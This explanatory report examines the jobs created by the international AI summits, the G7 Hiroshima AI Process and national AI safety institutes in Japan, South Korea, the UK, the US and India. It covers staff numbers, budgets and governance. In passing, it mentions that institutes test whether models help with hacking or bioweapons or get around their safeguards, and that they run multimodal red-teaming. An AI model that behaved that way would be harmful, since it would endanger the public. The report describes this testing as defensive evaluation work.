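# Career opportunities created by international AI summits and the Hiroshima AI Process

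## The summits, the Hiroshima AI Process and the posts it created

Since 2023, governments have met at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), and the Group of Seven (G7) has run the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced voluntary rules for developers of advanced AI. Both have created work for officials, diplomats, technical staff and policy researchers. Some of that work became new jobs, but much of it went to people who were already employed.

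The summit series began at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023. South Korea and the UK held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth is due in Geneva in June 2027. The G7, which predates the summits, consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no permanent staff, so the country holding the yearly presidency does most of the work. The G7 often gives tasks that last longer than one presidency to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that has a permanent secretariat.

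Several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which study and test AI systems for risk and advise government. They usually have no power to regulate. Japan's institute, for example, does not issue fines or approvals, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Post Election Japan*.

The pledges in a summit declaration create jobs only after a government or parliament finds a budget and a host body takes on the work. The host is usually an existing ministry or agency, which supplies the contracts, pay scale and office space. It may advertise the vacancy or ask for a secondment, in which a person works for one body while still employed by another. Governments can also skip most of these steps by giving an extra title to an official already on the payroll.

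Four kinds of employers offer these jobs. Ministries and embassies negotiate the texts and follow up on them. Safety institutes test systems and write technical guidance. International organisations manage the work between meetings. Think tanks, which rely largely on grants and contracts, analyse the results and make proposals for the next round.

### The Hiroshima AI Process, 2023 to 2026

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, during Japan's presidency. By the end of October, the G7 had published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, including testing systems before and after release, reporting on their capabilities and limits, protecting them against theft, and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. In December 2023 the leaders approved the Comprehensive Policy Framework,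 which combined these texts with an OECD report on generative AI, principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, and plans for joint projects. All of it is voluntary, so the jobs that followed were in persuasion, coordination and reporting, and no government had to hire inspectors to enforce it.

In May 2024 Japan set up the Friends Group for countries that support the process but don't take part in the G7's inner discussions. It started with 49 countries and regions. By April 2026 it had 56, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a set of slides from Japan's Cabinet Office on strengthening the country's AI safety institute. The group first met in person in Tokyo in February 2025 and produced an action plan in March 2026.

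The OECD opened the reporting framework in February 2025, though the safety institute's chronology puts the start in March. The framework is a questionnaire with seven headings, under which organisations describe how they identify risks, secure their models, govern themselves, handle incidents and so on. The OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had reported by September 2025, when the OECD published its first analysis. Version 2.0 followed in May 2026.

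Four parts of the Japanese government share the work. When the Cabinet adopted the country's first AI Basic Plan in December 2025, the Cabinet Office gave the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications the lead on the Friends Group, with support from the foreign and economy ministries, and kept overall coordination of the Hiroshima process. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), from the Cabinet Office, did not change this division. Someone who wants to work on Hiroshima policy in the Japanese government is therefore more likely to find the day-to-day work at the communications ministry, which also regulates telecoms and broadcasting, than at the foreign ministry.

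In November 2025, Japan's foreign ministry named an "AI policy officer" at every Japanese embassy and permanent mission. The foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, told colleagues about this the next month, according to *人工知能戦略本部（第３回） 議事概要* (2025), the Cabinet Office's minutes of the government's AI headquarters. By number of titles, this is probably the largest single batch of AI posts linked to the Hiroshima process. But Motegi said the ministry had designated the officers to keep track of AI developments in their host countries, and he did not mention recruitment. In a small embassy, the title has most likely gone to a diplomat who already covers the economy or science, so these posts should not be counted as new jobs.

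An expert centre also opened in Tokyo in July 2024 to support the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that brings specialists together for applied projects and now works under the OECD. The communications ministry is responsible for the centre, and both Basic Plans assign the centre to support practical projects on AI governance and AI use. It is closer to what a job-seeker would recognise as a new institution, with project managers and researchers rather than negotiators, but neither plan gives a staff number.

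At the OECD, secretariat staff maintain the questionnaire, help organisations complete it, publish the submissions and look for patterns in them. At each developer, people in security, model testing, legal affairs and public policy contribute to the answers, and one of them has to reconcile the contributions. Even with five contributors each, twenty reports would involve only a hundred people, most of whom presumably do this alongside other duties. Skill in preparing these reports is still marketable, because many of the same questions come up in corporate audits and in regulation elsewhere.

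### The Japan AI Safety Institute as an employer

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is the most visible of these employers. It opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. IPA has since changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute, including those for foreign affairs, defence and agriculture, along with five public bodies with technical expertise: IPA, RIKEN (a large general science institute), and the national institutes for informatics, communications technology and industrial science. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy for the institute, and a steering committee under the director handles its projects.

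In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute calls itself a "virtual organization". Its staff work under the differing information rules of their home organizations, and the institute concedes that its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. A year earlier, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) said that many people in its secretariat were on secondment from government and private companies. Colleagues there may include IPA employees, ministry officials on two-year rotations and engineers still paid by a company.

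In March 2026 the institute had six teams. The strategy and planning team dealt with ministries, companies and budgets. The framework team wrote guides, and the technology team worked on methods and tools for testing. The security team studied attacks on AI systems, and the standards team followed international standard-setting. The utilisation team ran a working group in which more than 30 organisations tried out safety evaluation in fields such as robotics and healthcare. Every team except utilisation had international coordination among its listed duties, so people with technical job titles do a good part of the diplomatic work that came out of the summits.

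By July 2026 the structure had changed. In a presentation that month, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) showed only three teams: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. It gave no reason for the change. The new structure fits what the government wanted by then, an institute that tests models itself instead of mainly writing guidance about testing, but it is unclear whether the old framework and standards work moved into the evaluation team. The institute's listed leadership also grew, from a director and two deputies in June 2025 to a director, three deputies and an executive officer for strategy and governance in July 2026.

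Akiko Murakami has been the director since 2024. She worked at IBM's Japanese research laboratory before joining the insurer Sompo, and she is still group chief data officer at Sompo Holdings. Few national regulators could let their head hold both roles, but the institute can because it is an advisory body. The arrangement gives it a leader with industry experience whom a civil-service salary alone might not have attracted. It also means that the most senior job in Japanese AI safety is not currently a full-time public career.

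### Promises and headcount

In December 2025 Japan's government and ruling party moved to enlarge the institute. Asia News Network, in *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025), reported that a draft of the first Basic Plan would double its workforce of roughly 30. On 19 December a policy group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), an urgent proposal that called for 60 staff, secondees from every ministry and the freedom to pay specialists more than civil servants earn. The same morning the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the AI headquarters to aim for 200 staff, the scale of the British institute. Four days later the Cabinet adopted the plan, which called for expanding staffing "immediately" to about twice the existing level.

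| Date | Source | Staff in post | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Asia News Network | roughly 30 | double, "immediately" (draft plan) |
| 19 December 2025 | Liberal Democratic Party | 30 | 60 |
| 19 December 2025 | Japan's Cabinet Office, quoting Takaichi | no figure | 200 |
| 23 December 2025 | Japan's Cabinet Office, first Basic Plan | no figure | about twice the current level |
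| 31 March 2026 | Japan AI Safety Institute | about 30, part-timers included | no figure |
| 7 April 2026 | Japan's Cabinet Office, slides | 31, concurrent posts included | 60, then 100 |
| 14 July 2026 | Japan's Cabinet Office, second Basic Plan | no figure | "expand staffing", no number |

More than three months after the order to double its staff immediately, the institute was about the same size as before. The figure of 31 includes people who also hold posts at IPA or RIKEN, so the full-time equivalent would be lower.

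The roadmap in the April slides also dates the targets, with 60 staff in the fiscal year that runs to March 2027 and 100 within about three years, by fiscal 2028. It gives no date for Takaichi's figure of 200. Even if the institute met every target, it would have only half that number in the spring of 2029. For an applicant, the 60 is the more reliable figure to plan around, and the 200 is better read as a statement of political interest.

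By then the government had put ¥8.8 billion from its fiscal 2025 supplementary budget into strengthening the institute, about 23 times the ¥380 million in the previous year's supplementary budget. The listed uses are evaluation methods, test environments, computing power and commissioned research, which create work for contractors and partner laboratories as well as for J-AISI's own staff. Salaries need steadier funding than a one-year supplementary budget. The ruling party had asked for regular operating grants from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry, but in April the Cabinet Office was still treating stable funding as a matter for study. The Cabinet Office also wanted to become a joint supervisor of the institute, which would require a change in the law.

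J-AISI attributes its slow growth to a shortage of AI specialists in Japan and abroad, and to limits on the treatment of civil servants, which make hiring harder still. The ruling party's proposal on pay addresses the same obstacle. The institute's limited ability to do research probably deters applicants too. In an unusually blunt assessment, Cabinet Office officials wrote that it lacks the staff and equipment to build its own evaluation tools or run its own tests. They added that it depends on the work of the national laboratories but cannot direct them, and that it has ended up producing guides for companies because it lacks people and money. Researchers who want to examine the most advanced models have little reason to join until the institute can do that work, which it cannot do without them. Higher pay would help, as would computers and access to models. The institute has started cooperating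 with developers through an October 2025 agreement with the American developer Anthropic to share evaluation methods.

The government's quickest remedy was to second staff from ministries. From mid-February 2026 it asked them to lend 13 people for one or two years each, starting between April and July. The number was still provisional in April. Five would draft safety guidelines for sectors such as healthcare, robotics and finance, or work on data quality and certification. Three would work on AI security and national security, and three on administration, including contracts and personnel. One would survey how people use and misuse AI. Only one would liaise with foreign institutes, a small share for a body that originated in diplomacy. The government had mid-ranking officials in mind, at assistant-director or section-chief level.

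These were requests, so the posts may not all have been filled. If all 13 people had joined the 31 already there, the institute would have had 44 people, 16 short of 60. The rest would have to come mainly from direct recruitment, and the Cabinet Office reported that the institute was already looking for engineers, with a focus on researchers. Direct recruitment gives outsiders their best chance, because only people who already work for a ministry can be seconded from it.

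In July 2026 the government repeated the order in its second Basic Plan, which claims that the institute's functions have grown stronger but calls for a fundamental strengthening and for recruiting more people with technical expertise. The first plan set a goal of doubling, but this passage gives no number. The institute's presentation of 1 July doesn't give a staff total either, so the two documents don't show whether the secondees came. The only growth they show is a larger leadership team.

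### Whether Hiroshima created the institute

J-AISI now presents itself as a product of the Hiroshima process. Its July 2026 account describes the institute as opening "following the Hiroshima AI Process" and mentions no summits. In June 2025 it had credited both Hiroshima and the summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. Cabinet Office slides from April 2026 give a different account, in which the British summit prompted the UK and the United States to set up institutes, and Japan's followed after Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, gave the order in December 2023. The slides don't mention Hiroshima in their account of the founding, although they feature it prominently elsewhere.

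The dates fit either version. Kishida gave his order in the same month that the G7 approved the Hiroshima framework and within weeks of the Bletchley Park summit, and "following" may only mean "after". The design of the institute is better evidence. In the Hiroshima texts, the G7 asks developers to test their systems and report on them, but does not require governments to open a testing body. The British and Americans supplied the model for such a body, along with the name, and J-AISI's original duties specifically include cooperation with the UK and US institutes. Japanese ministers also use the UK institute as their comparison when they discuss how large J-AISI should be.

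The Hiroshima AI Process had already committed Japan to leading on AI governance abroad, which gave Kishida a reason to set up J-AISI quickly. J-AISI became the third AI safety institute in the world. Its 30 or so posts resulted at least as much from the Bletchley Park summit, so crediting them to Hiroshima alone would overstate the number of jobs the G7 process created. The process accounts more directly for the Friends Group work at the communications ministry and the reporting staff at the OECD.

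## The Seoul summit, Korea's AI Safety Institute and the international network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments endorsed the AI safety institutes that the UK, the United States and Japan had recently opened, and said they wanted to link them in a network. South Korea announced that it would open an institute too, and planned about 20 new jobs there. The network has mostly meant extra work for people its members already employed.

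### What governments signed in Seoul

Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, and Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, co-chaired a leaders' meeting by video link on 21 May. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the United States and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration. They attached a statement of intent on AI safety science, which proposes the network. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement. India and Kenya took part at ministerial level but did not sign the leaders' declaration.

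The wording, published in full in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), left each government free to do very little. The leaders "support" efforts to create or expand safety institutes. In the statement of intent, they express a "shared ambition" to develop a network, whose members' joint activities "may include" exchanging information about models and building tests together. The ministers plan to share test data "as appropriate". None of the texts sets a budget, a number of staff or a deadline for opening an institute, so a government could sign all of them without hiring anyone.

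The UK government described the agreement more boldly in its press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), saying it had "committed nations to work together to launch" the network. Germany and Italy both signed the statement of intent, but neither was among the first ten members. The US government instead confirmed Kenya as the last of the ten in September 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

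The Seoul Declaration also supports putting the Hiroshima code of conduct into practice and acknowledges the Friends Group. This made sense diplomatically, but it gave a small group of officials more work. CSIS pointed out that the G7, the OECD, the United Nations and the new network all needed time from the few government staff with real expertise in AI governance.

### Korea's institute opens inside ETRI

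Korea acted on its announcement within six months. Officials visited the British, American and Japanese institutes, and in October 2024 the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) presented its plan to put the new institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research institute, with offices in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Ten ETRI employees and some staff seconded from other institutions would start the work, and about 20 new people would join from 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* (2024). The commonly cited figure of about 30 staff therefore includes roughly ten people who already worked for ETRI.

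On 12 November the ministry appointed Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, as the first director. He was already a specialist member of GPAI. The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024) reported that his three-year term runs to 11 November 2027. The ministry will have to fill the post again then, about five months after the Geneva summit.

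When the institute opened on 27 November, ETRI had assigned eight people to it, two fewer than planned. The staff was due to grow to 18 by January and eventually to about 30. The Asia Business Daily said the institute was already short of staff for international cooperation, and compared it with its British counterpart, which then had about 130 people and reportedly paid up to 200 million won a year. Kim told reporters that his institute would be a collaborative body, not a regulator. A consortium of 24 companies, universities and other institutions started the same day, with the institute as its hub.

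The October plan had three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page keeps roughly that structure:

- The policy and international collaboration section studies policy, follows trends abroad, works with other countries' institutes and deals with AI risks to national security.
- The framework section classifies risks, evaluates AI systems and builds the infrastructure for doing so.
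- The research section plans and carries out more basic work on AI safety.

A separate section provides research support. Relations with foreign institutes thus formally belong to the policy section, while at J-AISI nearly every team did some of this work.

### Six evaluators in September 2026

Almost two years after the opening, Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly, obtained figures from the science ministry and the institute, and Korean media reported that the country had only six people evaluating AI safety. The number is correct, but it counts only the people who test models in the institute's evaluation office. The office had seven staff, one of whom handled legislation and norms, according to the ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*. The other six run AI models to see whether the models can help with hacking, give out dangerous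 biological information or get around their developers' safeguards.

The figure of six leaves out the institute's director, support staff, and policy and research sections. If the institute has reached its planned size of 30, the evaluation office would be a little under a quarter of it.

Lee's office also collected figures for other countries. 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026), a report in a Korean business daily, compares Korea's six with 200 for the UK in its headline. But the British figure covers everyone at the institute, so the closer comparison is with its technical staff of more than 100, which is still far more than Korea's six.

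| Country | Date | Staff | Who is counted | Target | 2026 budget, won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2024 | about 130 | all staff | none given | none given |
| UK | September 2026 | about 200 | all staff, over 100 of them technical | none given | about 121.6 billion |
| United States | September 2026 | 34 | "related personnel" | 80 | about 23.2 billion |
| Japan | September 2026 | 31 | all staff, concurrent posts included | 60, then 200 | over 80 billion, with the supplementary budget |
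| South Korea | November 2024 | 8 | ETRI staff assigned to the institute | about 30 | none given |
| South Korea | September 2026 | 6 | technical evaluators only | none given | 8.9 billion |

The two 2024 rows come from The Asia Business Daily and the rest from Lee's figures, which do not cover Singapore or the EU. His number for Japan is the same as the Cabinet Office's count in April, so it may not include anyone who joined over the summer. The United States figure of 34 is for "related personnel", which may or may not include managers and administrators.

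Korea's institute is also short of money and equipment. It has five servers with the graphics processors that run AI models, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee's office judged this too little to test the largest models properly. The British institute has priority access to £1.5 billion worth of national computing resources.

Some growth in funding is likely. The government's budget proposal for 2027 gives AI safety and trust 27.4 billion won, up 36% on 2026, according to 박 (2026) in the *Electronic Times* article *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. This money also has to pay for work on deepfakes, ethics and impact assessment, so the institute will get only part of it. The full 27.4 billion won is 0.3% of the science ministry's budget. Spending on AI models, computing and data would rise by 116%, to 6.1 trillion won, so the government is creating far more work in building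 AI than in checking it.

### What the director wants to build

Kim described his plans in an interview with ZDNet Korea in November 2026, shortly before the institute's second anniversary. By then his staff had evaluated models from the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other AI products are built. They had also helped check AI systems before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly put them into use, and had worked with a Singaporean institute to study the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools.

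Kim has asked the government for a test facility that Korean companies could share, cut off from outside networks in case a test goes wrong. He also hopes to open a website early in 2027 where the public can report harm from AI. Both would need staff, but *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026) gives no budget or number of posts for either. The institute and the ministry also started a scheme in November in which 80 participants, who should not be counted as staff, report AI errors for the institute to verify.

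Testing whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from testing whether it is addictive for teenagers, so Kim wants specialist companies to do much of the evaluation work while his institute helps them improve. If they do, more of Korea's new evaluation jobs may be in private firms than at the institute.

Kim's more ambitious idea is for Korea to serve as a neutral evaluator if the United States and China ever need one, since they may not be willing to let each other examine their most advanced models. In August he told the British that Korea would support a joint evaluation system run by the national institutes. *AI 안전 평가 선도하는 영국…한국도 국제무대 나설 수 있을까* (김, 2026) describes this as still only a concept. Six evaluators and five servers could not support it, and adding evaluators would not be enough without access to the models, which Kim says Korea will have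 to secure through diplomacy and legislation.

### The network as a source of work

The international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The statement of intent does not provide for a secretariat, so the members' own staff organise the meetings, write the papers and run any joint tests. The UK has been the network's coordinator since December 2025, so its institute is the most likely place to find a job working mainly on the network.

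The members met again in San Diego that month, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which they published on the UK AI Security Institute's website in February 2026, sets out the results. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, give estimates of uncertainty and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They also wanted evaluations to cover different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work less well in some of them. Korea has a practical interest in this because, according to Kim, the same system can get different safety results in Korean and in English. This is one of the better arguments for a national institute with its own evaluators.

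The document listed questions on which members had not agreed, and several institutes then took up one each. Singapore's AI Safety Institute wrote about how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it, including how to choose risks, create realistic test environments, find representative data and combine automatic scoring with human judgement. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible, except details that could help someone misuse a model. France's institute wrote about how evaluators short of time and computing power should set priorities, and advised them to ask first what decision the results will inform. The EU AI Office's safety unit also contributed to the series, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), published by Canada's innovation department, ISED.

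In July 2026 the network met in Seoul, alongside another research conference, and issued its first guidance document. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is meant for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. Kim wants to encourage companies of this kind in Korea. The network's members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

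Smaller meetings add to the work. The Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 researchers and engineers from the two countries (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). The Korean side presented its policy research and model evaluation, including attempts to make models misbehave through media other than plain text. People doing this work need to understand the tests, so it is hard to assign to a generalist diplomat.

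The international network seems to have created few jobs of its own. It has probably made some existing jobs easier to defend when budgets are set, because an institute needs spare staff to take its turn writing guidance or hosting a meeting.

### New names, and what happened to the jobs

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in San Diego in December 2025. The British government linked the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development" in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). Two months earlier, Kim had told the news service MLex, in Yoo's *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (2025), that the leading institutes were turning from hypothetical dangers towards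 malicious uses of AI, and that cooperation remained strong despite changes in US policy.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's staff has grown by about half since late 2024, and it is still part of the same government department. Its tests focus on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and AI systems that act on their own. It also still researches other subjects, such as how chatbots persuade people.

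The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has remained within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) throughout. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months as director, and that NIST's director took over as acting head. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information.

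By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). But some of its guidance work has continued. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about how to evaluate the extra ability AI gives its users, which was issued under the centre's new name.

Some senior American jobs were moving, and the others changed title. There is no sign of a general cut, and Lee's figures show a plan to more than double the staff. The work itself has changed more than in Britain. NIST now says the centre's duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and securing US dominance of international standards. Someone who joined in 2024 to build a common science of safety with other countries might find the international work quite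 different today.

Congress could make the centre's position more secure by establishing it in law. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill to do this, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte also proposed an amendment to raise the centre's funding to $100 million, but withdrew it because he thought it was too early to know what the centre would need, FedScoop reported.

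### A technology counsellor in Seoul

Embassies do some of the work between summits. The British Embassy in Seoul, for example, has a counsellor for technology and digital trade, Jack Minty. On 15 May 2026 it hosted a discussion of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI that the Seoul texts had backed. The embassy organised the event with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a large policy research institute.

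People in several of the jobs that the summits support took part in the event. Minty opened it with a speech on international cooperation, and one of the report's lead writers presented the findings. Kim announced a Korean edition with 26 cases from Korean companies, universities and public bodies. The head of KDI's Center for International Development chaired a panel with Kim, the lead writer and two Korean professors. A research associate at the centre wrote KDI's account of the event, *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026).

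A counsellor in this position has to know which local institutions matter, find a partner with an audience and bring over an expert from home. Minty's title also covers digital trade, so AI safety is probably only part of his job, as it is for Japan's AI policy officers. Diplomats who want to work on AI safety will usually do so as part of a broader technology or economic posting.

### What the AI Basic Act adds

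Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has not made the institute independent. Lee wants to amend the Act to give the institute legal independence, with its own budget and control over personnel. He argues that being part of ETRI makes it harder for the institute to recruit specialists and evaluate models independently. This arrangement has drawn similar criticism since the institute opened.

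The arrangement also has advantages for employees. ETRI is an established research institute with many other projects, and it would continue to exist if a later government lost interest in AI safety. An ETRI researcher assigned to the AI Safety Institute could probably return to other work at ETRI. Someone hired specifically for AI safety may not have that option, and would gain more from Lee's amendment if the government also paid for the posts.

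## The Delhi summit, India's institutions and the summits to come

In February 2026, India hosted the largest of the AI summits, a year after announcing its own safety institute. The summit created a lot of short-term work for officials and think tanks. But as of October 2026 the government had still not formally set up the institute, and it is hard to identify a permanent post that the summit created.

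### What governments agreed in Delhi

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) organised the India AI Impact Summit under the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that also provides computing power, datasets and training. The summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a paper for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, gives attendance as about 300,000, with delegations from over 80 countries (Rai, 2026). *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, gives about 600,000, with delegations from more than 100 countries (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). The summit included a public exhibition with over 300 exhibitors, so most attendees probably had no part in the diplomacy.

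Seven working groups prepared the summit's results, covering skills, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, energy and resilience, access to AI resources, and economic development. More than 100 countries took part in the groups, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government briefing. In most of those countries, an official who already covered technology probably took on the extra work of reading drafts.

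Ninety countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, endorsed the declaration (Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. In it, governments "take note" of a charter on sharing AI resources, a network of scientific institutions, and the Global AI Impact Commons, a library of successful AI projects. They promise no money or staff for any of these and do not name a body to run them.

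Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, promised to publish anonymised findings about how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. The second promise is more likely to lead to hiring, because a company can't test a model properly in a language that none of its evaluators speak.

The largest sums announced around the summit were for infrastructure. Nolan (2026) reported a $200 billion boost in investment in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Enterprises pledged $100 billion by 2035 for data centres that run on renewable power. This investment will create jobs for builders, engineers and data-centre operators, but for very few people who work on governance.

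The government's follow-up also focused on using AI. After the summit, 62 ministries and departments sent MeitY 762 problems they hoped AI could help solve, according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*, which reprints a government release. Someone who wants to bring AI into Indian public services has far more options than someone who wants to negotiate AI agreements.

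### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, announced the institute on 30 January 2025, according to *Media Interaction on IndiaAI's safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025), a notice from NeGD, the government's e-governance division. The next day, IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) explained that the IndiaAI Mission would "incubate" the institute as a hub, which universities, research bodies and companies would join to take up projects.

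IndiaAI gave more detail in a call for partners, which opened in May 2025 and closed in July after an extension. Each partner would set up its own "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell". The hub would divide the technical work among the cells by expertise and fund it through grants. Universities, public research bodies, companies, trusts and start-ups could apply. The institute's mandate covers tools and benchmarks for measuring AI risks, guidelines suited to India, and training.

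India's institute would rely on many hosts, unlike Korea's, which relies on one. Most of the researchers would work for a partner, such as one of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), and their posts might last only as long as the grant. People looking for this work can therefore look for vacancies at the partners as well as the ministry. Judging by the contact address, a fellow working on GPAI at MeitY answered applicants' questions, so temporary staff may also have handled some of the institute's administration.

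Official accounts differ on whether the institute exists yet. In the call for partners, IndiaAI described it as already established. The Press Information Bureau wrote in February 2026 that India was still establishing it, but in March New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it as "working". The release that Vikaspedia reprinted, which came out after the summit, again described it as "being established".

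The most recent official evidence is from October, when Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said the mission would add more safety projects once the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). A week earlier, Hindustan Times had published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). The institute probably had projects and a network of applicants by then, but still did not formally exist as an organisation 20 months after the minister announced it.

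Neither the call for partners nor the summit briefing gives a headcount or budget for the institute. The government's AI governance guidelines, released in November 2025, recommended giving it "adequate resources", which suggests that it did not yet have them.

The IndiaAI Mission has selected 13 projects on responsible AI. Universities, start-ups, companies and civil-society organisations are carrying them out, on subjects such as bias, privacy, deepfake detection and ways to audit algorithms. The projects employ people now, though the number of staff is unknown. The mission had 13 of these projects before the summit and still had 13 in October.

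India was not among the ten founding members of the international network of safety institutes. Until it sets up its own institute, it also has no obvious body to represent it at the network's technical meetings. Jobs in India therefore offer fewer chances to attend these meetings, which are one of the more interesting parts of the work in other countries.

### Posts in the ministries

On 13 April 2026, MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, a committee that coordinates policy across ministries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group* (2026). The governance guidelines also proposed a committee of experts to advise on technology and policy. Members of such bodies normally have other jobs, so any new posts would be for staff who write papers and follow up on decisions.

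Civil servants hold the top positions in the IndiaAI Mission alongside their ministry posts. Shrivastava is also a joint secretary at MeitY. In January 2025 the chief operating officer was Kavita Bhatia, and the chief executive was an additional secretary at the ministry. An outsider is unlikely to get one of these jobs by applying.

The foreign ministry published the declaration, and its spokesperson joined MeitY's ministers and senior official at the closing press conference, according to Digital India (2026). There is no sign that the foreign ministry created posts like the AI policy officers at Japan's embassies. Indian diplomats worked on the summit, but MeitY was in charge.

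New rules might eventually create more work than the summit did. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, when the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). When it appears, companies, law firms and think tanks will need people to analyse it and write responses.

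However, the ministry does not seem to be planning a large safety bureaucracy. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) reported that in September the ministry saw no reason for India to slow its AI push and was concentrating on applications, though it was also concerned about safety.

### How think tanks took part

Carnegie India was a "knowledge partner" to the summit's working group on economic growth and social good, and it contributed to the Global AI Impact Commons. On 30 April, ten weeks after the summit, it published its collection of essays, one of which assesses the Commons. A footnote discloses the connection, which matters because Carnegie India was reviewing a project it had helped to build.

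The six authors were a fellow, an associate fellow, a senior research analyst and three research analysts, all in the organisation's Technology and Society programme. Their jobs are in technology policy, and the summit was one of their subjects for several months. Tejas Bharadwaj, who wrote about the summits' changing approach to safety, had also written about a failed Indian rocket launch and cybersecurity. Adarsh Ranjan, who covered data centres, had studied digital services in Pacific island countries.

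Research analysts wrote or co-wrote several of the essays, so a summit can help junior staff publish under their own names. But it does not always help people early in their careers, because think tanks can ask a retired official to write about the summit instead of hiring anyone. Rai, whose paper came out within days of the summit, is an honorary senior fellow and a former Comptroller and Auditor General of India.

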